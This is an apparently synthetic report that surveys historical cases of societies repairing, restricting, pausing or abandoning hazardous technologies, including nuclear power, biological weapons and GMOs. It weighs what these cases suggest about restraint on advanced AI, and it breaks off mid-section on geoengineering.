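# When societies simplify or give up hazardous technologies: historical cases and what they predict for advanced AI

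## What counts as simplifying or giving up a technology

After a bad accident, people can fix the technology that failed, use it in fewer places, replace it with something simpler, or stop using it. Fixing it is so common that it needs little explanation. It is harder to explain why a government, company or electorate has given up a working technology when it still wanted what the technology supplied. Italy, for example, closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum, and governments agreed by treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scholars disagree about how rare such cases are, what caused them and whether they did any good. Anyone forecasting how people will treat a new and dangerous technology has to take some position on that disagreement, because the past cases are the reference class from which a forecaster takes a starting probability.

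Most forecasters now have advanced AI in mind, meaning general AI systems at least as capable as the best of 2026, including systems that act on their own for long periods. Mia Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, wrote that incidents of harm from AI had surged as its use spread, and that current ways of preventing them might be falling short. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others want an immediate halt to work that pushes general AI further. Many people who find their arguments unproven are waiting for a warning shot, a visible accident that does limited harm but shows that a much worse one is possible. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 forum post that supports the halt, argues that they may wait in vain. People get used to harms that grow gradually, and a government may respond to an AI-assisted attack by buying more AI for defence. It may also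 be unclear whether AI was involved. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, nobody could at first confirm that AI had played a part. How much weight these doubts deserve depends a good deal on what societies did after earlier accidents with other technologies.

### Hazard, accident, crisis, warning shot

A technological hazard is a danger that arises from a technology itself, through accident, side effect or failure. The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, published by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), gives as examples industrial pollution, nuclear radiation, dam failures, transport accidents, factory explosions and chemical spills. A natural event can trigger the failure, as an earthquake and tsunami did at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in 2011. UNDRR's newer *Hazard definition and classification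 review* (2025) lists chemical hazards separately from technological ones, but this report counts manufactured chemicals as technologies.

UNDRR leaves armed conflict out of its definition of a hazard, and a bomb that explodes as intended is not an accident, a side effect or a failure. This report still covers decisions about weapons, but under the wider category of restraint. Restraint includes any choice not to develop or use a technology that someone had reason to want, whether or not there was an accident. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, covers a narrower class of cases, in which an actor passed up something of value out of concern for harm to others.

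Safety researchers use the word accident more strictly than most people do. David Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, defines an incident as any unexpected and unwanted departure from a system's normal behaviour, whether or not it causes a loss. An accident is an incident with a non-trivial loss, and a disaster is a very serious accident, with deaths or extensive damage to property. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, also distinguishes accidents by cause. In a component failure accident, something breaks or someone errs, and better work could have prevented it. In a system accident, several failures, each easy to handle alone, interact in a way that nobody foresaw. His example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, where four failures coincided, three of which had happened before. Better parts and training are a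 sensible remedy for component failures but a much weaker one for system accidents. Perrow also observes that investigators usually blame the operators first, which makes retraining look like enough.

Whether something is a crisis depends on what people believe. In *The Crisis Approach*, Boin and 't Hart (2007) speak of a crisis when a community perceives an urgent threat to its core values or life-sustaining functions and has to deal with it under uncertainty. Three Mile Island was plainly a crisis, even though AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) rates its harm as too small to measure. A serious danger with no immediate effects, such as climate change, may never feel like one. *The Politics of Crisis Management*, a handbook chapter, holds that nobody can establish whether crises have become more frequent, because they are subjective. A list of responses to crises therefore includes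 only responses to dangers that people noticed.

Writers on risk use "warning shot" loosely. One definition that AI Impacts records requires a global catastrophe, a standard that neither Three Mile Island nor Chernobyl would meet. The looser term "warning sign" covers any event that raises concern about a kind of risk. The sense adopted above lies between the two. Its weakness is that it depends on somebody concluding from an accident that a worse one is possible. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government calculated that American plants had released gas or other chemicals with the same catastrophic potential 17 times in 20 years. Perrow cites the figure to show how many things must go wrong together before a release becomes a catastrophe. It also shows that many near misses can pass without anyone taking warning from them.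 People also take warnings from events that have little to do with the technology. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events behind European opposition to genetically modified organisms (GMOs), but rates its relevance to GMOs as low.

### Five responses, from repair to abandonment

The responses run roughly in order of how much the society gives up.

Repair means keeping the technology and adding safeguards, rules or training. For example, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled ten million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed a law that phased in double hulls. AI Impacts notes that the same law banned some tankers from Prince William Sound, where the spill happened. That ban is an example of restriction to some uses, in which the technology stays legal and in service, but only in some places or for some purposes.

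Simplification replaces a system with one that has fewer parts, links or hazardous materials and does the same job, sometimes less well. A county that goes back from voting machines to paper ballots still holds elections, but with a simpler system. The simpler system is not always older or worse. Perrow points out that the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine.

A moratorium is a halt that lasts until a set date or until a condition is met. National bans on GMOs amounted to a de facto moratorium in the European Union, and AI Impacts counted it as still in force in 2023. Abandonment ends the use or development of a technology, by law, policy or the owner's decision. Germany chose to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima.

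The order is only approximate. A moratorium of a few weeks may cost less than a simplification that takes engineers ten years, and a moratorium that never ends amounts to abandonment. Real decisions also combine the responses, as the tanker law did. The distinctions still matter because people who call for "something to be done" about a hazard often mean different things. For systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, Perrow recommends abandonment, a sharp cut in scale, or a complete redesign to make them simpler. He does not include repair, the response most owners would offer.

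### What "voluntary" means

A society gives up a technology voluntarily if it chooses to stop while it still has the money, skill and supplies to continue. No outside power can have forced it to stop, and some people in the society must still have wanted what the technology provided.

Many apparent cases fail this test. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, treats the fall of the Western Roman Empire as collapse, because insolvency and defeat produced the simpler society that followed. He contrasts it with the Byzantine state of the seventh century, which cut its administration and paid its soldiers in land, and he calls such systematic simplification "truly rare". Even Byzantium is a doubtful example of a free choice, since the emperors could choose how to cut back but not whether to do so. Samuel Alexander (2012), in *Resilience through simplification*,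 reports that Tainter himself describes the Byzantine change as temporary and forced by a gross shortage of resources.

Losing a skill is different from choosing to give it up. Byzantine education in the same period shrank to little more than basic literacy and numeracy, presumably without any emperor ordering it. Obsolescence doesn't count either, because people give up only what they no longer want. When siege guns ended the advantage of stone castles, builders replaced a design that was no longer useful with low, thick walls that could stand up to cannon.

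Some voluntary decisions to give up a technology provide little evidence about hazards. Congress stopped funding the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, because its costs kept rising, not because of safety concerns. The United States could have paid for it but preferred to spend the money elsewhere. Alexander uses "voluntary simplification" more broadly, for a way of life in which people progressively reduce their use of energy and resources. A country can give up one dangerous technology while its economy grows, so his question and this report's may have different answers.

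In practice, the causes of giving up a technology are mixed. By the time of the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities had already cancelled many planned reactors and safety regulation was already tightening, so AI Impacts says only that the accident reinforced the trend. If new safety rules make a plant more expensive to run and its owner closes it because it loses money, the closure will look like a commercial decision, even though the loss came from a decision about hazard. When a good substitute exists, a ban may only speed up a change that buyers would have made anyway. A country may also be able to keep a plant running when the firm that owns it cannot. It therefore seems better to treat voluntariness as a matter of degree and to ask how differently each case would have gone without the hazard.

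### Five questions for every case

1. What happened? This covers the event and the harm it did, but also what was under way before it. An accident that arrives in the middle of a decline will tend to get the credit for the whole of it.

2. Who decided? Congress wrote the tanker law, Italian voters settled the future of their reactors, and European supermarkets took GMOs off their shelves after campaigns against them. The decider's interests matter because, as Boin and 't Hart remark, one man's crisis may be another man's opportunity.

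3. What replaced the technology? A substitute is another way of getting most of the same benefit at a bearable cost. Sometimes there was none, and people went without.

4. Who paid? The people who bear a hazard and the people who bear the cost of removing it are seldom the same. Tainter notes that in a hierarchy the benefits of complexity often go to those at the top while those at the bottom pay for it. Simplification can be just as lopsided: Byzantine emperors halved their soldiers' pay twice, to a quarter of the old rate, before they gave them land.

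5. Did the choice last? A reversal is a later decision to take up again what had been given up. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and later reopened some of them.

### Four views of the record

The most sceptical view is that societies do not give up useful technologies. Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, offers a theory that supports this view, arguing that problems are inevitable and that solving them usually takes more complexity and resources. Others think people have given up technologies more often than they remember, and the cases that AI Impacts collects help test this claim. A third view is that giving up a technology can do more harm than the hazard itself, because technology also protects people. Boin and 't Hart cite the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky for the related point that hospitals, computers and fire trucks have made once-routine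 crises fewer and smaller. A fourth view is that engineers should simplify hazardous systems instead of abandoning them. Much of the case for this comes from Perrow, although he accepts abandonment as an option for the worst systems.

Some of these views are compatible. How often societies give up useful technologies is a question of fact, and someone could believe both that they do it often and that they are usually wrong to do so. Evidence bears on a narrower set of disagreements.

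People disagree about what causes societies to give up a technology. A sceptic about restraint will note that American utilities were cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and conclude that the accident finished off an industry already in trouble. Someone who thinks restraint is common will point to Germany, which decided to close all its reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan. People also disagree about how much substitutes matter. If every society that gave up a technology had a good replacement available, then these are cases of replacing one technology with another, and they give little reason to expect restraint over a technology that has no replacement.

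Whether a halt lasts is harder to separate from what rivals do. A halt that ends as soon as energy prices rise was a delay, whatever it was called, and competition is an obvious reason for a halt to end. Tainter describes the arms races of early modern Europe, in which each state quickly matched its opponents' advances and costs rose without lasting advantage to anyone. If that is the normal pattern, a country that gives up a valuable technology while its rivals keep it will either return to it or suffer without it. The opposing claim is that restraint sometimes lasts even when rivals carry on. One well-documented case of this, in which the technology was valuable and had no substitute, would be stronger evidence than many cases in which giving it up was easy.

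## The view that societies do not give up useful technologies

On this view, a society that still wants what a technology provides, and has no better way of getting it, will not go without it for long. Governments may ban the technology, but people will evade the bans or the bans will lapse. Bans that last will turn out to cover things that few people wanted. Supporters argue that rivals gain on whoever stops, that someone will eventually build whatever can be built, and that societies solve problems by adding to what they already have, so they tend to give up a lot only when they collapse.

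### Competition

If a technology makes an army stronger or a factory cheaper to run, a state or firm that gives it up becomes weaker than the ones that keep it. Leaders may understand the hazard and still keep the technology, because giving it up alone would leave the hazard in the world and add the danger of defeat or bankruptcy.

The arms races of early modern Europe show how much rulers would pay to keep up. By Tainter's account, several states increased their armies tenfold between 1500 and 1700. The cost of fielding a soldier rose by 500 per cent in the decades before 1630, and Spain's debts grew by 3,000 per cent in the century after 1556, despite the wealth of its American colonies. No advantage lasted, because any ruler with money could hire mercenaries and buy the new weapons, and when one state threatened to dominate, others allied against it. Siena spent so much on the latest fortifications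 against Florence that it could not afford an army, and it lost its independence.

Siena kept the technology and still lost, so its fate does not quite prove that giving up a weapon is fatal. The European record supports a weaker claim, that rulers acted as if giving one up would be fatal. The argument also depends on how much a technology adds to a country's relative strength, so it does not apply to changing the gas in refrigerators, which makes a country no easier to invade.

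Governments compete for research and industry as well as territory. In 1996 the US Congress stopped federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Anders Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development* that the work continued with private money, and that American states funded it themselves so that it would not move overseas.

Competition can also favor simplification. Tainter observes that many businesses in the late twentieth century became more competitive by simplifying their management and cutting costs. The argument from competition is therefore strongest for weapons and whatever makes production cheaper, and much weaker for things that a society maintains at a loss.

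### The completion conjecture

Even if every present rival agreed to stop, somebody might start again later. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectured more generally that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. Sandberg illustrates this "technological completion conjecture" with examples. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters flew a few centuries later. Charles Babbage planned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

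Taken literally, the conjecture is false. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, while any civilisation has only finite matter and time, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting and cares instead about whether an advanced civilisation will be able to do any significant thing that it, or some small group within it, wants to do. Scholars of technology often stress path dependence, meaning that early accidents and choices steer later development. The conjecture implies that such accidents do not matter in the very long run.

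Part of the reason for accepting the conjecture is statistical. A large population always contains outliers, and the easier a technical feat becomes, the fewer people have to want it for it to happen. Sandberg's most disturbing example is the nuclear bomb. It requires rare materials and expensive, specialised plants, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. He thinks that if household ingredients had been enough, the discovery could plausibly have ended civilisation once it became widely known. He treats this as a reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true.

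However, the conjecture is weak as a prediction about particular decisions, because it has no time limit. It is consistent with a ban that holds for three hundred years, or with a world in which everyone knows how to build some device and nobody does. The case of Babbage's calculator is somewhat encouraging for people who want delay. According to Sandberg, the workshops of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough, yet the machine went unbuilt for more than a century and a half although no one had forbidden it. If neglect can delay a technology for that long, a determined prohibition might do so too.

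Sandberg's review of past bans is less fatalistic than the conjecture might suggest. He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can make the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to get it are strong, or when many regulators, developers and customers have a say. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because anyone can copy and carry computer code. Governments have had more success in restricting the materials and key components of nuclear weapons, although Sandberg attributes this more to political pressure than to law. He adds that none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective.

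The review includes human reproductive cloning, which most countries banned after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Sandberg attributes the ban's success to very low demand, and he may well be right. But if sceptics explain every lasting ban by deciding afterwards that few people wanted the technology, they make it true by definition that societies do not give up useful technologies. A fair test needs evidence of demand from before the ban, such as orders, budgets, prototypes or profits.

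Someone who fully accepts the conjecture can still favour a moratorium, because the order in which technologies arrive matters. Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and the New World escaped its great epidemics. He recommends that societies speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first.

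### Kelly's survey of prohibitions

The conjecture is about the very long run. Sceptics can find evidence of how long actual bans have lasted in *The Futility of Prohibition*, a web essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past thousand years and found about 40. He counted official injunctions against a specific technology by a culture, a religious group or a nation, and left out bans by individuals and small localities.

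Kelly concluded that bans on technologies are rare, hard to enforce and not much longer than the time the technologies would have taken to become obsolete anyway. Among the longest were bans on guns in Tokugawa Japan (one century), silk reeling in Italy (two centuries) and ocean-going ships in Ming China (three centuries). More recent bans were shorter, which he attributed to faster technical change. He also argued that prohibition only postpones a technology, because a technology banned in one place will thrive in another and later return.

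Kelly's analysis of how long bans lasted has a serious flaw. He plotted the length of each ban against the year it began, and he included only bans that had ended. A ban that began in 1950 can appear on a chart drawn in 2010 only if it lasted 60 years or less, while one that began in 1400 could have lasted 600. The points would tend to slope downwards even if bans had been equally durable in every century. The chart also omits bans still in force, which are the cases in which a society gave something up and has not gone back.

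The count of 40 is also hard to interpret, because whether it is small depends on how many technologies anyone seriously wanted to ban. Kelly's rule excludes decisions by owners, refusals of funding and projects that stopped before there was anything to prohibit. It also includes bans that had nothing to do with danger. France prohibited machine-made cotton fabric to protect household businesses in the countryside. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, which Sandberg attributes largely to the dairy lobby. Such laws may lapse as soon as the protected trade loses its influence, so their duration is poor evidence of how long people will do without something that frightens them.

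Some of the history is also doubtful. Sandberg describes the content, length and effect of the Chinese sea bans, usually dated from 1371 to 1727, as highly debatable. Officials meant the bans to suppress piracy and insurgency, and their purpose and severity changed between dynasties. If anything, this doubt helps the sceptic, because it weakens one of the longest cases on the list.

Kelly's point about obsolescence supports the view that societies can give up useful technologies. If a ban lasts until the technology is obsolete, the society has gone without it for its whole useful life, and the ban's supporters have succeeded unless a newer version brings back the same hazard. Kelly believes that this is what happens, but a list of how long bans lasted cannot show how often. He grants that it is much harder to say whether bans worked while they lasted.

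He is also an advocate of technology. The introduction to his talk in Carnegie Council's *What Technology Wants* (2010) includes his opinion that a greater variety of technology gives everyone more options, including later generations. His survey is reasonable evidence that nationwide bans are uncommon, but it provides very little evidence about how long they last.

### Tainter's theory of complexity

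Joseph Tainter's theory of complexity offers a reason why societies seldom try to remove anything. He defines complexity as both the number of different parts in a society, such as roles, institutions and technologies, and the organisation that makes them work together. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Nate Hagens, he illustrated this with the American landings in North Africa in November 1942. The United States shipped 500,000 different types of item, but loaded them so haphazardly that troops had to unload almost everything to find anything. Tainter called that complicated but not complex. Loading the ships in reverse order, with the items needed first on top, would have added the missing organisation.

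Tainter argues that societies become more complex as they try to solve problems. A society that faces an enemy, a famine or an epidemic usually responds by adding technology, offices, specialists, rules or information. Societies accept this complexity because it usually works and they can add it quickly to what they already have, not because people enjoy it. Tainter cites a study of !Kung foragers in the Kalahari, who got all the food they needed by working two and a half days a week and preferred leisure to a surplus.

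Every addition to a society's complexity takes labour, time, money and, ultimately, energy. Before fossil fuels, people in more complex societies worked harder, and they could feel the extra effort, which limited complexity. In industrial countries, fossil fuels supply so much of the energy that complexity seems to take no effort.

The returns then diminish because people adopt the easiest and most effective solutions first, and those that remain take more resources and achieve less. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers extended milking into the winter, improved their feed and kept things cleaner. Each cow gave 50 per cent more milk, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 per cent. Tainter also divides American life expectancy by the share of national product spent on health care, and finds that this index fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1930 and 1982. The index is crude,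 because nobody would expect life expectancy to double when the share of spending doubles. Still, the general pattern is plausible, and even his critic Alexander accepts it.

Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, defines collapse as a significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity within a few decades. As returns on complexity fall, a society has less in reserve. High costs leave it too weak or too poor to deal with a sudden shock, though they do not bring it down by themselves. Since shocks keep coming, one will probably be too large for it to withstand.

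Rome is his best-documented example. Its early conquests paid for themselves. After the Romans seized the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC they stopped taxing themselves, and the annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget. When expansion ended, the government still had to defend and administer the provinces, but had to pay for this out of each year's harvest. In AD 64 Nero began to reduce the silver in the coinage. After half a century of invasions and civil wars in the third century, Diocletian and Constantine doubled the size of the army and taxed and regimented the population to pay for it, and peasants fled the land. In 476 Germanic troops whom the government could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

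A society can delay collapse by finding more energy, through conquest or fuels such as coal and oil, but Tainter thinks the relief is temporary because returns eventually fall again. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, Tainter (1996) argues that systems of problem solving either receive growing energy subsidies or collapse in the long run.

Tainter acknowledges that no ancient society that collapsed kept the records a quantitative test would need, so his 1988 book instead examines three societies in detail: the western Roman Empire, the Classic Maya and the Chacoans of the American Southwest. Because all three collapsed, the sample cannot show how many other societies reached the same point but avoided collapse.

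The argument has a bigger gap when applied to hazardous technologies, because Tainter's subject is the total complexity of a society. A treaty that bans one chemical can add to that total, since it requires negotiators, inspectors and customs rules, and the replacement may require a new industry. His theory gives good grounds for expecting repair after an accident, since repair adds complexity, but much weaker grounds for thinking that a society cannot give up a particular machine.

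Tainter told Hagens that legislatures drop or cut some activities all the time to afford others. But when Hagens asked for any society that had found a large source of energy and turned away from it, Tainter could not think of one. Countries that have closed working nuclear power stations might be examples, though they had other sources of power.

### The Byzantine exception

The Byzantine Empire is the only large, complex society that Tainter knows to have simplified itself and recovered. Plague reached it in 541 and killed between a quarter and a third of the population, including many taxpayers. Early in the seventh century the Persians conquered Syria, Palestine and Egypt. The emperor Heraclius made the first of the two pay cuts in 616, debased the currency and eventually won the provinces back. After a decisive defeat in 636, the empire lost them permanently to Arab armies. Tainter told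 Hagens that the Arab conquests cost the empire about half its revenue. The second pay cut came around 659, and even then the government could not pay its troops.

Soldiers instead received land that came with a duty of hereditary military service. Because the army supported itself, the state could simplify its fiscal administration. It also merged civil government in the provinces with the military. Cities across Anatolia shrank to fortified hilltops, and the economy came to depend on self-sufficient manors.

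The empire remained in danger, and an Arab force besieged Constantinople for more than a year in 717 and 718. But the army now produced wealth as well as consuming it, and Tainter argues that soldiers fought better because they were defending their own farms and families. The Byzantines regained control of Greece and the southern Balkans during the eighth century. After 840 their empire nearly doubled in size, and in the early eleventh century Basil II extended its frontier back to the Danube.

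Tainter called the Byzantine simplification a strategy in 2006, but he told Hagens in 2022 that the Byzantines had not planned it and that it was really a collapse. He knew of no other example. His later description fits the events better, because the main cuts came after losses of people, land or revenue. The case is also weak evidence about hazardous technologies, because the Byzantines gave up salaries, offices and towns but kept their weapons. The recovery came so long after the reforms that other causes could have contributed.

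Even so, the case counts against a simple version of the argument from competition. The Byzantine Empire had powerful enemies on several sides when it cut itself back drastically, and it later became the leading power in its region. Tainter (2014) argues in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* that a resilient society must keep some problem-solving capacity in reserve for major challenges. In 659 the Byzantines had very little of that capacity left. A society with plenty in reserve could more easily choose to simplify, but it would also be under less pressure to do so.

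### Can a society dissolve its problems?

In *Voluntary simplification as an alternative to collapse* (2014), Samuel Alexander accepts most of this theory but rejects Tainter's conclusion that a society can cut its consumption voluntarily over the long term only if it is lucky enough to meet no new problems or ignores the ones it meets. Alexander replies that a society can also reconsider what counts as a problem. A country with a powerful neighbour may worry about its security and raise an army, or focus on prosperity and open trade. If it wants security, it can fight, build a wall or negotiate a treaty. Its citizens may also disagree about whose problems deserve the money. These judgements affect how much energy a society needs, so Alexander argues that some expensive problems could be "dissolved rather than solved" through a change of values.

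This is a good answer to the claim that voluntary simplification is incoherent. Tainter's premises do not rule out a society that wants less and so has fewer problems to solve. Alexander says much less about whether a real society could get there. He cites psychological research suggesting that many Western consumers would be better off with fewer goods and more free time, but even if that is right, they may not choose to simplify. The movements he places his hopes in, such as eco-villages and transition towns, are marginal by his own account, and they exist inside complex states that supply defence and hospitals.

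Alexander is nearly as pessimistic about governments as Tainter. Because they depend on taxes, and therefore on growth, he sees almost no prospect that they will plan an economic contraction. In the 2014 paper he recommends voluntary simplification because he sees no other alternative to collapse, but he concedes that its chances of success do not seem high at all. The lack of an alternative may be a reason to attempt simplification, but it is not evidence that a whole society can do it.

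Dissolving a problem is hardest in cases like Alexander's own example of military spending. He calls arms races typically zero-sum and would rather see the money go to food, health or the climate, but he also observes that when one nation invests, the others must. If one country stops regarding its neighbour as a threat, the neighbour can still arm against it. Such a rivalry dissolves only if both sides change their minds at about the same time, and each will want a way to check that the other has.

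Alexander's reply works better for a single technology than for a whole way of life. A society that gives up one pesticide or one type of power station does not have to want less food or electricity, as long as it has other ways to produce them. If it has none, people have to go without, and Tainter's pessimism applies in full. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Tainter is confident that people will not ordinarily forgo affordable things they want because of abstract projections about the future. A bad accident can make those projections less abstract, at least for as long as people remember it.

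## The view that technologies are given up more often than people remember

Tainter doubts that people will forgo things they want because of abstract projections about the future. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought the United States had done so at least once. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) points to the country's unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons, without preconditions. In his account, Americans realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue nations or terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer if it never made them. Treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) later turned the choice into law.

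Joy wanted to do the same with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared that their products could copy themselves, and that small groups could build them without large plants or rare materials. He rejected defensive shields because they would come too late and could be as dangerous as the threat. That left "relinquishment," his term for limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. A reply published a month later, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dismissed the idea as unrealistic.

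The American decision to give up biological weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy hoped. Competition usually gives a country a reason to keep a weapon, but on his account it gave the United States a reason to stop, because American research would have helped to arm its enemies. Few technologies give a country that reason to stop. The Soviet Union also continued its biological weapons research, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites as the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical. Joy conceded that technologies with a large commercial market would need inspection on an unprecedented scale.

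### Maas's survey of restraint

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has looked for many more cases. In comments on an online forum, he said his longlist had about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but that many needed much more analysis and his ratings of the strength of restraint were subjective. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, describes about twenty of them. The table sorts most of these by the reason he gives.

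| Reason Maas gives | Examples |
|---|---|
| Risk, together with cost or treaty commitments | Nuclear-powered aircraft; nuclear ramjet cruise missiles; American space-based missile defences |
| Treaties | Weather control programmes of the Vietnam era |
| Infighting or conflicts of interest | French hovertrains; delays to India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet long-range missiles |
| Money and attention went elsewhere | An American military programme to build "machines that think"; early neural networks |
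| Government policy | A ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan |
| Culture, or a mistake about the law | Early electric cars; mechanised sawmills in England |
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle, which weavers lacked for five thousand years |
| None | Most national nuclear weapons programmes; radiological "death dust"; a ten-gigaton bomb; OGAS, an early Soviet "internet"; half a billion copper needles in orbit for radio communications |

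Only the first row clearly shows people stopping because of danger, and even there cost or a treaty also played a part. Maas himself writes that only a few cases of restraint seem to have been due to genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

He does not name an accident as the reason for any of them. His essay gives each example a line at most, so some of the fuller histories may include accidents, but many of these projects stopped before they could have had one. The survey is therefore poor evidence about how societies respond to disasters, but better evidence that governments sometimes stop early, before armies and customers have come to depend on a technology.

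The individual entries need checking. Maas says that the Japanese ban on guns lasted 250 years, while Kelly counted one century. The nuclear weapons programmes are the most useful entry, because there is an estimate of how many there were. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 and abandoned the majority. A programme with staff and a budget is also evidence that somebody wanted the weapon. But the total includes programmes that were only considered, and a government that only discussed a bomb gave up much less than one that had started to build it.

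### Are cases of restraint undercounted?

Maas argues that there are probably more cases of technologies being given up than anyone has listed, for two reasons. People remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control, but a weapon that nobody built is little known and may have left no public record. People also reinterpret the cases they know about. When a state drops a promising technology because of its risks or cost, later observers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had seen a chance.

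The second point shows a weakness in the sceptics' argument. If they can attribute every cancelled project to technical failure and every lasting ban to low demand, no historical example can count against their view.

But the same gaps in the record allow a compiler to make the opposite mistake. If somebody proposed a machine and nobody built it, a compiler looking for restraint can assume that restraint was the reason, just as easily as a sceptic can assume that the machine was infeasible. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It may have gone unbuilt because the idea appalled officials, or because no military had any use for a bomb of that size. The electric car is an even more doubtful example of restraint. According to Maas, American drivers turned away from it because they came to see petrol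 cars as more masculine and because they aspired to go touring. But the batteries of the time were badly suited to the long journeys that touring involved, so part of his cultural explanation is really technical.

Many technologies also go unbuilt without anyone deciding against them. Matt Clancy, who writes a newsletter on innovation, describes the search for new technologies as haphazard and incomplete. A few inventions get an early lead, often for accidental reasons, and then attract most of the later effort. If that is right, it is normal for a possible technology to go unbuilt, and its absence is little evidence that people were willing to go without it.

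Technology Stories' *Counterfactual history and the history of technology* distinguishes two purposes for asking what might have been, causal and critical. Someone criticizing how things turned out can point to any attractive path that people did not take. Someone counting cases of restraint has to make the causal claim that a particular group would have gone ahead if nobody had decided to stop, which requires evidence of both a workable design and demand.

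Officials who worried about a technology but let it continue also leave few traces, so the record undercounts failures of restraint as well as successes. Maas has shown that the remembered cases are a bad sample, and a sceptic should not treat Kelly's 40 prohibitions as close to a full count. But he has not shown how far off the sample is, or that correcting it would raise the proportion of technologies that people gave up.

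### Grace's list of valuable technologies

There is less doubt about demand when a technology is obviously valuable. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, but whose progress or adoption seems to have been drastically slowed by concerns about safety or ethics. She wrote the list to show that slowing down AI would not be a radical step. It includes fracking, genetically modified food, recreational drugs and a good deal of medical research. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

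Grace's most interesting example is genetically modifying people. It might make a country more competitive, yet hardly anyone pursues it, and as far as she knows countries did not explicitly agree to hold back. A person who edited the genes of babies in China went to prison. She thinks that stigma and similar local laws can produce the same behaviour in many places without a treaty. Countries with quite different cultures became similarly cautious about many of the technologies on her list. If she is right, the argument from competition is weaker than it looks, because when a country stops, its rivals may be stopping too, for the same reasons.

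We can still only guess how much any of these countries wanted modified people. Sandberg's explanation for the lasting ban on cloning is that few people wanted clones, and the same explanation may apply here.

The list also mixes different kinds of response. Regulators who put a vaccine through all the usual trials are adding a safeguard, which is repair. The strep A ban ended after about three decades. Early recombinant DNA researchers organised a moratorium, then replaced it with guidelines that prohibited only certain experiments. Most of Grace's examples show that societies slowed a technology down, which is a weaker claim than that they gave it up.

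She also describes a delay that could be mistaken for restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Nobody was holding penicillin back out of caution, so the delay suggests that a large public benefit is not enough to make someone act quickly. This matters for interpreting cases where the benefit was large and nobody acted at all.

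### Resisted temptations

The project at AI Impacts uses a stricter definition than either Maas or Grace. In a "resisted technological temptation", an actor forgoes a technology from which it might have expected to capture substantial value, because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. The American decision on biological weapons, as Joy describes it, would not qualify, because the United States was protecting itself.

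The researchers choose a promising candidate and answer a set of questions about it, including how much value the actor gave up. In the finished studies, they estimate this by comparing what the technology would have cost with the harm it would have prevented, first for the world and then for particular actors. Because the researchers pick promising examples, their studies can show that such restraint happens but not how often. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed only three cases that the project had investigated: geoengineering, human challenge trials and nuclear power. It mentions warning shots as part of the explanation only for nuclear power. CFCs, airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction were on a longer list of plausible cases that nobody had yet studied.

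### Geoengineering

Planes could spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet, but no country has tried it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects, such as lower output from solar panels and possibly poorer harvests, might cost another $100 billion a year or less.

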